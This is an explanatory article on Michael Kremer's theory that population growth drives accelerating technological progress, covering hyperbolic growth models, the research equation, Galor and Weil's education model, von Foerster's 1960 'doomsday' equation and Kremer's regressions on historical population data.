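# Population growth as an explanation for accelerating technological progress

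## What the explanation claims and where it came from

The population explanation of technological progress is a theory in the economics of long-run growth. According to this theory, more people produce more ideas, and better technology lets the world support more people, so progress has sped up over most of human history. The economist Michael Kremer gave the theory its standard form in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

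The theory starts from the fact that world population growth has sped up over the long run. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC (doubling in about 95,000 years or more), by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 (about 1,900 years), and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600 (about 950 years). In the 1960s growth reached 2 percent a year, fast enough to double the population in 35 years.

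| Year | World population | Average yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | less than 0.00073% (from 200,000 BC) |
| 1 | 170 million | 0.037% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.06% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.34% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 1.3% |

The population levels up to 1900 are Kremer's, and the latest one comes from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which relies on United Nations projections. The early levels are rough estimates from archaeology and anthropology, but the overall pattern would hold even if the true figure for 10,000 BC were half or double the one in the table. Growth after that date would still be more than twenty times as fast as growth before it, and slower than in the later periods. The last row does not show that growth has slowed since the 1960s, to 0.83 percent in 2026. The same projections have the world's population shrinking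 by 2084.

### The Malthusian economy and nonrivalry

Population size can measure technology only if population growth absorbs gains in output, an assumption that goes back to Thomas Malthus, who wrote on population at the end of the eighteenth century. When farmers on a fixed area of land learn to grow more grain per field, everyone eats better for a time, more children survive, and the population rises. But because the land does not grow, each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and income per person falls back to the level at which population holds steady. In this Malthusian economy, better technology increases the population but hardly raises income per person. The steady level of income can be above bare subsistence, and Kremer allows it to differ between countries depending on the incentives people have to raise children.

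Economists use A for the level of technology, which measures how much output the same people and land can produce. A is hard to observe directly, but in a Malthusian economy population grows as A grows. Faster population growth is therefore evidence of faster growth in A, which is why the theory can rely so heavily on estimates of past population.

The other building block is nonrivalry, which means that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. For example, two people cannot sew with the same bone needle at the same time, but once somebody has worked out how to make bone needles, any number of people can follow the method. Working it out takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million.

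If the population and the number of needle makers both double, there are twice as many needles, but the number per person stays the same. If the number of people who discover new methods also doubles, there are twice as many new methods, and everybody can use all of them. Technology therefore improves faster in the larger population, even though its members are individually no more inventive.

In a Malthusian economy, the better technology then feeds more people, some of whom will be inventors. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that in Kremer's model a disaster that shrinks the population also slows invention, roughly to its pace when the population was last that small.

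### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People often call any fast growth exponential. In the strict sense, exponential growth has a constant rate, like a savings account with fixed interest, so the time to double never changes. The loop between people and ideas gives a different pattern. If twice as many people improve technology at twice the rate, and population keeps up with technology, then the growth rate of population doubles whenever population doubles. This is hyperbolic growth. With p for population, t for time, and k and c for constants, the two patterns are:

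- exponential: (dp/dt)/p = k
- hyperbolic: (dp/dt)/p = c × p

Here is what each rule does to an imaginary population of 100 million that needs 800 years for its first doubling.

| Population at the start | Years to double, exponential | Years to double, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 800 | 800 |
| 200 million | 800 | 400 |
| 400 million | 800 | 200 |
| 800 million | 800 | 100 |
| 1.6 billion | 800 | 50 |
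| 3.2 billion | 800 | 25 |

After 1,600 years the exponential population has doubled twice, to 400 million. The hyperbolic population's doubling times, 800 + 400 + 200 and so on, add up to 1,600 years if the series continues forever. Infinitely many doublings fit into that span, so the formula gives an infinite population at its end.

If the growth rate is proportional to p raised to a power B, called the scale exponent, then B = 0 gives exponential growth, B = 1 gives the hyperbola in the table, and values in between give intermediate cases. For any B above 0, the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total. With B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and the imaginary population becomes infinite after about 2,700 years, compared with 1,600 when B = 1.

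Actual doubling times did not shrink steadily. In Kremer's series, world population took 500 years to grow from 50 million to 100 million, then about 1,100 years, from 500 BC to AD 600, to reach 200 million. The doubling that began in 1900 took only about 65 years.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about population and progress often run together three claims that could be true or false separately.

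One claim is that more people produce more ideas. It assumes that the share of people who work on new ideas, and each person's chance of finding one, stay the same as the population grows. The relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, which is seldom the population of one country. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and was far richer. Belgium had the education and institutions to use technology that had mostly been invented elsewhere. Comparing large and small countries that trade and exchange books is therefore a poor test of the claim.

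Even if the claim is true, a larger population may not make each person richer, because it also has to share limited natural resources. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, built a model with both effects and chose its parameters to fit real economies. They found that the gain from innovation outweighs the loss from sharing resources in the long run. Kremer was more cautious. His model has no exhaustible resources and no ultimate limit to technology, and he warned that if either were added, population growth could lower income per person in the long run.

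A different claim is that a larger share of people in research produces more ideas. A country can double its number of researchers without population growth by moving people from other work into research. Many economists use this to explain why progress has continued since birth rates fell. But a share that starts at 1 percent of the population can double only six times, to 64 percent. Kremer's model keeps the share constant, so his evidence from prehistory and the Middle Ages neither supports nor undermines this claim.

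The remaining claim is that technology raises population, as it does in a Malthusian economy. Hyperbolic growth requires both this link and the effect of population on technology. If more people produce more ideas but population stays the same, technology grows at a constant rate in the simplest version of the theory, without the kind of acceleration shown in the table. If technology feeds more people but does not depend on how many there are, steady technological growth produces exponential population growth. Kremer used this second case as the rival hypothesis in his statistical tests.

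In richer societies, a larger population may still produce more ideas, but better technology no longer leads to a larger population. At low incomes, people who became better off had more surviving children. At higher incomes they have fewer, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Anyone who predicts that the long acceleration will continue therefore has to assume another source of growth in research, such as a rising share of people working as researchers or machines that do research.

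### Kuznets, Boserup and Simon

Kremer drew on earlier writers for the claim that more people produce more ideas. The economist Simon Kuznets thought that his colleagues dwelt too much on the dangers of population growth, and he set out to describe its benefits in *Population Change and Aggregate Output* (1960). He supposed that 0.05 percent of any population are geniuses and that another tenth or so have well above average ability to find new facts and inventions. A larger population would then contain more of both, provided that the added people were as well educated as everyone else. He expected discoveries to increase more than proportionally, because discoveries in one science help the others and because creative work thrives where many thinkers are in close contact, as in large cities. Kuznets called the argument "clearly venturesome" and conceded that, in his data, differences in population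 growth did little to explain why some countries' incomes grew faster than others'.

Ester Boserup (1965), in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, focused on how population growth pushes farmers to improve their methods, whereas Kuznets focused on the number of inventors. She studied traditional farming and concluded that its methods were unlikely to change unless a growing population forced the change. In her view, crowding spurs invention, and people adopt a more productive but more laborious way of farming when the old way no longer feeds them.

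The two views differ on what happens to invention when people become better off. If need drives invention, richer people should make less effort to invent. Kremer objected that income and the pace of technological change have risen together over most of history, and he sided with Kuznets. His objection is strongest for the last few centuries. Under his own Malthusian assumption, incomes hardly rose before then, so the objection leaves Boserup's account of traditional farming mostly intact. The demographer Ronald Lee had already combined Boserup's idea with Malthus's in a 1988 model, and Kremer's model is similar.

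The economist Julian Simon made the case for population growth most forcefully in *The Economics of Population Growth* (1977) and *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). The resource in the second title is people, with their skills and imagination. In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter from a later edition of that book, Simon gives the strong version of his view, that what additional people add to useful knowledge outweighs, in the long run, all the disadvantages of population growth. Besides scientists, his inventors include a taxi dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy her cabs and a supermarket clerk who wraps meat faster.

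Simon also argued from prehistory. Ten thousand years ago almost everything was still undiscovered, so improvements should have been easy to find, yet they came extremely slowly. Simon attributed this partly to the small number of people alive to look for them. He granted that there was also little knowledge to build on, and the slow pace alone cannot show which mattered more. He credited the basic idea to William Petty, who in 1682 thought an "ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

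### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a formula that becomes infinite at a finite date has a singularity at that date, as every hyperbola does. Kremer notes that without the demographic transition, his equation would give an infinite population in finite time, and an earlier paper, apparently in jest, had put the date at 13 November 2026. A singularity in this sense is a property of an equation, which must stop describing real populations at some point before that date.

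In debates about the future, "singularity" means a period of extremely fast technological change, after which human life would be very different. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, cites an early example from Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster progress that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including machines that design better machines and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events. Only one involves infinite progress in finite time, and he found few people, if any, who think it plausible. He complains that critics nevertheless confuse this meaning with the others and dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible.

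Neither sense implies the other. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. If a quantity A grows at the rate dA/dt = A × log A, the number of its digits doubles at regular intervals, but A is finite at every date. Conversely, a hyperbola can fit a real process closely for a long time and then stop fitting well before the date of its singularity, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

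## Kremer's model, step by step

Kremer gets hyperbolic growth from two equations. One describes how technology limits population, and the other describes how population improves technology.

### From technology to population

For a farming economy, Kremer writes total output Y as

Y = A × p^α × T^(1 − α)

where A is the level of technology, p the number of people and T the amount of land. The exponent α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output depends on labour. The remainder, 1 − α, is the share of land. Since the amount of land does not change, he sets T at 1, which leaves Y = A × p^α.

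Income per person, y, is output divided by p, or A × p^(α − 1). The exponent is negative, so adding people to the same land lowers income per person. With α = 2/3, doubling the population multiplies output by only 1.59, and income per person falls by 21 percent.

Let ȳ be the income at which a Malthusian population holds steady. In the simple version of the model population adjusts immediately, so income is always exactly ȳ. Solving for the population that produces this income gives

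p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 2/3, the outer exponent is 3, so a 1 percent rise in technology, A, supports about 3 percent more people, and a 26 percent rise supports twice as many.

### From population to technology

In the second equation each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the population, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Kremer also assumes that existing technology helps inventors in the same proportion as it helps farmers, so that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then

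(dA/dt)/A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

(dp/dt)/p = g × p/(1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic rule, with the constant c equal to g/(1 − α).

The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/p instead of p. Under this rule 1/p falls by the same amount, c, every year:

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) − c × t

A quantity that falls at a steady pace reaches zero, and when 1/p is zero, p is infinite. Turned the right way up, the path is

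p(t) = p(0)/(1 − c × p(0) × t)

and it becomes infinite after 1/(c × p(0)) years, which is 1 divided by the growth rate at the start. A population growing at 1 percent a year under this rule has 100 years left, and its next doubling takes up half of them.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) plots 1/p for the actual world population. The points from 1700 to 2000 lie close to a falling straight line, which reaches zero in 2030 if extended. The same equation describes a chemical explosion in which the speed of the reaction is proportional to the product of two concentrations, as *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) explains. There, too, the model is no longer valid where it predicts an infinite value.

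### A worked example

When Kremer fitted the equation to his population estimates for the last million years, he found a coefficient of 0.524 and an intercept close to zero. In round terms,

growth in percent per year = 0.524 × population in billions

The table compares the growth rates this formula gives with actual rates. In the first three rows, the actual rate is the average from that date to the next one in Kremer's data. The last row uses the World Bank's rate for 2024, from *Population Growth for World* in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database.

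| Year | Population | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 4.3% | 0.96% |

With growth of 1.6 percent in 1960, the formula has population reaching infinity about 63 years later, in 2023. It gives 5.7 billion people for 1990, close to the 5.3 billion in Kremer's data, then 12 billion for 2007 and 23 billion for 2015. Actual growth was faster than the formula's in the 1960s and slower in the 1980s, so the totals were still close in 1990 even though the growth rates had diverged.

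World population growth peaked in 1963 at 2.3 percent, according to Our World in Data. Under the formula, today's population would be growing at 4.3 percent a year, more than four times the actual rate, and would double in under twelve years. Using the slightly lower population of 8.2 billion from the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) barely changes this result.

The date at which the formula makes population infinite also depends heavily on the starting point. With the same coefficient, that date is about 1720 starting from the population of the year 1000, 2012 starting from that of 1800, and 2049 starting from that of 2026. One reason is that the formula leaves out disasters. World population fell from 360 million in 1200 to 350 million in 1400, a period that included the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and every such loss postpones the date. The coefficient is therefore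 better for summarizing how fast populations of a given size have tended to grow than for predicting when anything will happen.

### If richer people invent more

In the simple model, research productivity, g, is constant. But Kremer noted that it was low in some poor and populous countries, such as India and China, and inferred that it might rise with income. If so, a larger population contains more potential inventors, but each is poorer and less likely to invent anything.

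To see which effect is larger, he lets g be proportional to y^δ, where δ (delta) measures how sensitive invention is to income. With technology held constant, the growth rate of technology is then proportional to p^(1 − (1 − α)δ), so more people speed up invention as long as δ is below 1/(1 − α). He takes one third as a generous estimate of the land share, 1 − α, since landlords usually got less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies do some work that needs little land. That puts the threshold at 3, which means extra people slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income.

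Suppose that the population doubles and income per person falls by 21 percent, as above.

| Each person's chance of inventing is proportional to | Total invention after the doubling |
|---|---|
| income | up 59% |
| the cube of income | unchanged |
| the fourth power of income | down 21% |

Adding capital, such as tools and buildings, to the model raises the threshold further. With shares of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, extra people would slow invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the seventh power of income.

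This calculation applies to a population that grows for some outside reason, such as a government's payments for children. In the model's long run, population grows because technology has improved, and income stays at ȳ. Research productivity therefore does not fall as population rises, and the acceleration is the same as before. The model is thus compatible with poor, crowded countries that do little research, since they may have a low ȳ, for instance because their customs favour large families.

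### The general research equation

A further generalization concerns the effect of existing technology on new inventions. Kremer took it from a 1992 draft of the paper that Jones (1995) published as *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In its general form the research equation is

dA/dt = g × p^λ × A^φ

The crowding exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when the number of people looking for them rises by 1 percent. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. λ is below 1 if people often duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they stimulate each other or can specialize more, as Kuznets expected of people in cities.

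The knowledge exponent, φ (phi), describes how existing technology affects the search. If φ is 1, every invention adds the same percentage to technology, as in the simple model. If φ is 0, every invention adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, even the absolute amounts shrink, because ideas get harder to find. Jones argued that models in which the growth rate rises with the scale of research, as it does when φ is 1, do not fit the record of industrialized economies.

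In a Malthusian economy A is proportional to p^(1 − α), so we can replace A in the research equation and find how population grows. Its growth rate is proportional to p^B, with

B = λ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

The scale exponent B determines whether growth is exponential (B = 0) or faster than exponential (B > 0). If λ and φ are both 1, B is also 1. The next table keeps λ at 1 and lowers φ. Its last column includes capital in the model and gives land a share of only 0.1, which replaces 1 − α in the formula.

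| φ | B, land share 1/3 | B, land share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Population growth can continue to accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, because each improvement in technology supports a more than proportional increase in population, and the additional inventors can more than make up for the harder search. With a land share of one third, acceleration disappears only when φ is −2 or lower. This result holds only while better technology still raises population. Once it no longer does, technology stops adding the inventors who offset the harder search, and a φ below 1 matters much more.

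A lower B also postpones the singularity. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the solution for any B above 0. The time left until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At the growth rate the formula gives for 1960, lowering B from 1 to 0.67 would put the singularity 95 years away instead of 63.

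### Why φ cannot be much above 1

Population data alone cannot identify λ and φ separately, because different pairs of values give the same B. In one serious rival to the theory, λ = 0 and φ = 4 (with a land share of one third), so population has no effect on invention. Technology speeds up its own growth and population follows. The growth rate of population is still proportional to its level, so the historical series would look the same.

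Kremer rejects this alternative with modern data. If φ were 4, a doubling of A would raise the growth rate of technology eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that much.

He extends the argument to every value above 1. If G is the growth rate of technology and population is constant, the research equation implies

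dG/dt = (φ − 1) × G²

If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises, and the higher it gets, the faster it rises. Growth of income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, so in the twentieth it should have risen by more than another 1.5 percentage points, to over 3.5 percent. It did not, so he concludes that φ is at most 1.

The argument is very strong for large values of φ but much weaker for values just above 1. If φ = 4 and technology grows at 2 percent a year, the growth rate in the equation becomes infinite in less than 17 years. With φ = 1.1, growth of 2 percent would rise to only 2.5 percent in a century, which is well within his limit. The comparison with the nineteenth century rules out such a value only if φ also caused the acceleration then, but growing populations or better institutions may have caused it instead.

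Kremer acknowledges another possible defense of the rival model, that φ was near 4 for most of history and fell below 1 only recently. He finds this implausible because systematic science has replaced much of the old tinkering, which should have made one discovery more likely to lead to the next. He also thinks that research needs human activity, which a model with λ = 0 leaves out. Yet he himself allows for periods of high φ, suggesting that inventions came in related groups during the industrial revolution and when people in the Americas discovered agriculture. His case against the rival model therefore rests partly on his comparison of regions that had no contact with each other.

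If φ is at most 1, λ must be at least as large as B. Kremer's regressions put B at about 1 or somewhat higher, so λ must also be about 1 or higher, and total invention must rise at least in proportion to population. By adding an assumption about modern growth, Kremer also derives specific values, λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5. These values mean that people searching for ideas help each other more than they get in each other's way, but that the same number of them raises technology by a smaller percentage as technology advances.

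### Why income rises and births then fall

The simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately, so income never changes, which is plainly false for the last two centuries. People cannot have unlimited numbers of children, so Kremer replaces this assumption with a curve that relates population growth to income. Population shrinks at very low incomes and is steady at ȳ. As income rises above ȳ, population grows faster, until growth reaches its maximum rate at some higher income. Beyond that, population growth slows as people get richer.

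For income to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α = 2/3. Suppose population can grow by at most 2 percent a year.

- Technology grows by 0.1 percent a year. Population has to grow by 0.3 percent, for which income needs to be only a little above ȳ.
- Technology grows by 0.5 percent a year. Population has to grow by 1.5 percent, and families have enough surviving children for this only if they are noticeably better off.
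- Technology grows by 1 percent a year. Population would have to grow by 3 percent, which is impossible, so income per person rises by at least a third of a percent every year.

Income therefore rises slowly as progress accelerates, long before population growth reaches its maximum. Once technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, income keeps rising. When families pass the income at which population growth is highest, births decline and a smaller share of each year's progress goes to feeding additional people, so income grows even faster. Population growth stops following the hyperbola because people have become richer, without any famine or environmental collapse.

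With the coefficient of 0.524 and a maximum of 2 percent, the break comes at a population of 3.8 billion, which the world passed shortly after 1970. The agreement proves little, because the coefficient and the maximum both come from the same population series.

In this version of the model, the equations imply that income must rise, but Kremer assumes that richer people have fewer children. He builds that assumption into the curve, based on studies of fertility and several theories about its causes. For example, higher wages make a parent's time more expensive, and the effect is larger when women's wages catch up with men's. He left quantitative modeling of the change to later research.

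After the break, technology can continue to accelerate for a time. If φ = 1, its growth rate rises as long as population does. If φ is below 1, the growth rate probably still rises for a while, because the population growth of earlier decades has a delayed effect. The long-run outcome depends on population growth at very high incomes. If population growth is negative at those incomes, the population in the model shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of φ.

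### Acceleration without a singularity

Ronald Lee's 1988 model, on which Kremer built, has the same loop between population and technology, but neither quantity ever reaches infinity. This is because, in Roodman's account, the growth rates in Lee's model depend on the logarithms of population and technology, while those in the later model depend on the quantities themselves. A number's logarithm rises by the same amount each time the number doubles, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate in Lee's model but doubles the growth rate in the simple hyperbolic model.

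A reduced version with population alone shows how much this matters. An imaginary population of 100 million again takes 800 years to double for the first time, and each doubling raises the growth rate by its starting value. The next doublings take about 468, 332 and 258 years. These times shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit, so the population is finite at every date, even though it grows far faster than exponentially. It has doubled once by year 800, three times by year 1,600, seven times by year 2,400 and fifteen times by year 3,200. The corresponding hyperbola becomes infinite in year 1,600, when the population in the logarithmic version has reached 800 million.

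In Lee's equations, technological advance can also slow population growth directly, which can explain the fall in birth rates since the middle of the twentieth century. Roodman notes that Kremer's more conventional production equation brought back the possibility of a singularity. The loop between people and ideas therefore implies only that growth accelerates, and whether growth reaches infinity depends on the exact equations a modeller chooses.

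### When faster progress makes education pay

In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, the economists Galor and Weil (2000) set out to explain the fall in births that Kremer had assumed. In their model, parents decide how many children to have and how much to educate each one. Education takes time, so parents who want educated children can have fewer. Faster technological progress makes parents want more education for their children, while the level of income does not directly affect this choice.

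The idea goes back to the economist Theodore Schultz. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn everything they need by watching their parents, and school has little economic use. When methods change quickly, their parents' knowledge goes out of date, and being able to judge new methods for themselves becomes valuable. Galor and Weil cite evidence from India, where the green revolution's new crop varieties raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled.

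Parents in the model choose no education for their children when technological progress is below a certain rate. Above that rate, they choose more education the faster technology advances. Progress in turn depends on the population's size and education. These assumptions produce a history of growth with three stages.

1. In the Malthusian stage the population is small, progress is slow and nobody pays for education. Population grows a little with each improvement, and the larger population makes progress slightly faster. Income hardly changes for thousands of years.
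2. At some population size, progress becomes fast enough for education to be worthwhile. Educated people speed up progress, which makes education still more valuable. Because parents are also better off, they can afford to spend more time on children, and at first this effect is the stronger one. Income and population growth both rise.
3. Once parents are comfortably above subsistence, higher income no longer increases the share of their time that they give to children. Progress still increases the education that each child gets, so the number of children falls.

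An example with invented numbers shows the last step. Suppose parents spend 30 percent of their time on children, and a child without schooling takes 15 percent. Every adult then has two children, and because each child has a single parent in the model, the population doubles in a generation. If schooling raises the time per child to 30 percent, every adult has one child and the population stays the same.

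The stages match the broad record of Western Europe. According to Galor and Weil, total output there grew by 0.3 percent a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6 percent from 1700 to 1820, and population grew about two thirds as fast as output. That ratio fell to 40 percent between 1820 and 1870, and to 20 percent between 1929 and 1990. In England and Wales, people born at the start of the nineteenth century averaged 2.3 years of schooling, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. Annual births per thousand English women of childbearing age fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But schooling and family size could have changed together for other reasons, such as new laws or women's rising wages.

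Kremer criticized theories with a sharp break between stagnation and growth because they treat most of history as stagnant despite the wheel, the plow and the compass. Galor and Weil's model has such a break, but slow population growth during the Malthusian stage causes it.

The takeoff may not depend on population. Galor and Weil assume that the value of education depends on how fast technology changes, but they also discuss a variant in which it depends on how advanced technology is. In this variant the takeoff happens even if population never grows, because technology eventually becomes advanced enough to make education worthwhile. They prefer their own assumption because the variant requires new technology to have favoured skilled workers throughout history, and parts of the industrial revolution favoured unskilled ones. That is a reasonable objection, but the variant is still a coherent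 theory.

Their model also differs in its consequences for rich societies. If the population is constant, education keeps technology growing at a steady rate. If the population grows, progress keeps accelerating, and if it shrinks, progress slows down. The model does not determine which will happen. They point out that it also does not apply to today's developing countries, which can import technology that others have already invented.

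### What the model leaves out

Kremer lists several omissions from the model, the largest of which is probably institutions. Laws, schools and governments affect how much research a given number of people produce, but the model represents all of these effects with the constant g. Kremer argues that such differences average out over very long periods, but he expects them often to matter more than population over shorter periods or between countries. The model is therefore unsuited to explaining why one country overtook another within a century or two.

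The simple model also leaves out the slow spread of ideas, since it assumes that everyone in the world can use an invention at once. Kremer defends this assumption for inventions like fire, iron tools and the domestication of the dog, which had thousands of years to spread. But if contact between regions grew over time, the number of people who could learn from each other rose faster than the population. Some of the acceleration that the model explains by population would then be due to ships, roads and writing.

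The model also omits exhaustible resources and any final limit to technology. Its only natural resource is land, which farming does not wear out. A mine or an oil field yields less as people use it up, which has the same effect on output as a decline in A. With such resources in the model, technology would have to improve every year just to keep a constant population at the same income.

Finally, knowledge in the simple model only accumulates, while real societies sometimes forget. The Tasmanians, for example, lost the ability to make bone tools. If people lose a fixed percentage of technology every year, only a large enough population can replace the loss. With the coefficient from the worked example and a land share of one third, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC would have improved technology by about 0.7 percent in a thousand years, so a loss of 1 percent over the same period would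 have turned progress into decline. Kremer recognizes that forgetting could lead to stagnation or even extinction, but he considers this important only for very small groups, such as the people of Flinders Island near Tasmania, who died out about 4,000 years after the rising sea cut them off.

Roodman simulated a related model in which technology, capital, education and population all decline unless people renew them. He ran it twice with the same initial population, but changed the initial stocks of the other three by about a third of one percent. The economy with the smaller stocks fell into permanent poverty. The other barely changed for a very long time, then grew explosively.

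## World population over ten thousand years and more

If more people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, world population should grow faster the larger it gets. Three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois reported this pattern in 1960, without an economic theory to explain it. In 1993, Kremer tested for it in a much longer population record. Later critics have asked whether anyone knows the early populations well enough for such a test.

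### The doomsday equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the way biologists model animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as they get crowded, because they compete for food, and in the end their number levels off. The three authors thought people might be different because they can communicate. In their view, people who form ever larger coalitions come to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play it better. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with the number of people. This gives the formula

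N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is the population in year t, t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite, and K and k are constants. If k is 1, this is the hyperbola of Kremer's simple model.

They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, checked that the estimates were not copied from each other, and chose the constants that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The best value of k was 0.990 ± 0.009, and the data typically lay about 7 percent from the curve. The best value of t₀ was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026.

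In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his co-authors gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so their calculation allowed any date from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

They also ran the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's data. For 10,000 BC it gives 16 million, four times Kremer's figure. It gives a population of one person 200 billion years ago, and they noted that even astronomers had not proposed a universe that old.

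The next table compares the formula's predictions with the actual populations in the years after it was published. The actual figures up to 1990 are Kremer's, and the last is the World Bank's.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.45 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
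| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted, by about 13 percent in 1970. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the real population fell behind the formula around 1993. The gap then widened quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

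The formula's good fit from 1960 to 1990 is weak evidence that population growth was hyperbolic, because exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart over a few decades. Steady growth of 2 percent a year from the 1960 population would have given 5.5 billion people in 1990, which is closer to the truth than the formula's 5.0 billion.

How seriously the "doomsday" prediction was meant is still in dispute. The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed it in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, published in *Science* in 2026. Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall credits von Foerster's paper for its modelling and early successes and records its eventual failure, but misses that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, recalls that he wanted to show how hopeless it is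 to extrapolate with a fixed model when people can adapt, and also to urge people to do something about population growth before the planet's limits did.

The paper supports the second of these aims more clearly than the first. It ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature, by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. It mentions taxes and legislation as ways to do this. Yet the paper also claims to be able to predict doomsday to within about ten years, and says that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. MacEachern reports that the birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people simply choosing to have fewer children.

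### Kremer's regressions

Kremer divided the last million years into 37 periods and compared the population's growth rate in each period with its size at the start of that period. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population size would not predict growth. A regression, which fits a straight line to the data, would then give a coefficient of zero on population and a positive intercept (the growth rate of a tiny population).

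He found the reverse. The coefficient was 0.524, as in the worked example above. That is about twenty times its standard error of 0.026, which measures how far chance alone is likely to have shifted the estimate. The intercept was almost zero. Differences in population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92).

Kremer's periods range from 700,000 years to ten. Wars and epidemics average out over a long period but can dominate a short one, so he also ran a version that gives long periods more weight. To check that the result did not depend on guesses about prehistory, he repeated both versions using only data after 200 BC.

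| Data | Coefficient | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 periods | 0.524 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| After 200 BC | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| All periods, weighted | 0.504 | 0.037 | 0.62 |
| After 200 BC, weighted | 0.548 | 0.038 | 0.79 |
| 11 periods of about 200 years | 1.11 | 0.155 | 0.85 |

The last coefficient is higher because growth speeds up within each long period, so the average over 200 years exceeds the rate at the start. Three older sets of estimates, by Durand, Deevey and Clark, gave coefficients of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.50, though Durand's had only five observations. The relation also held separately in Europe, China and India. It was weakest in China, where population size accounted for 30 percent of the variation.

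Kremer then estimated the scale exponent, B, from the data instead of assuming that it was 1. Using all the data, he got 1.03 with weighting and 1.43 without. When he left out the years after 1960, in case the fall in birth rates had distorted the result, he got 1.22 with weighting and 0.91 without. He warned that quite different exponents fit almost equally well, so these estimates are rough.

He also looked for dates at which the relation changed, using Chow tests, which compare a single line for the whole record with separate lines before and after a given date. Much depends on the choice of data and weights:

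- For 1970, when growth had begun to slow, the weighted version shows little sign of a break, and the unweighted version does show one.
- For 200 BC the weighted version again shows none. The unweighted version suggests that the earliest populations grew faster than the line implies, which Kremer thought might come from the settling of new land, from biological evolution or from chance.
- For 1800 he found no break in the full data, but it is possible to find one if the data stop in 1960.

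The possible break in 1800 matters most for the theory, because a rival explanation would predict a change in the relation around the industrial revolution. Kremer accepted that research may have become more productive at that time.

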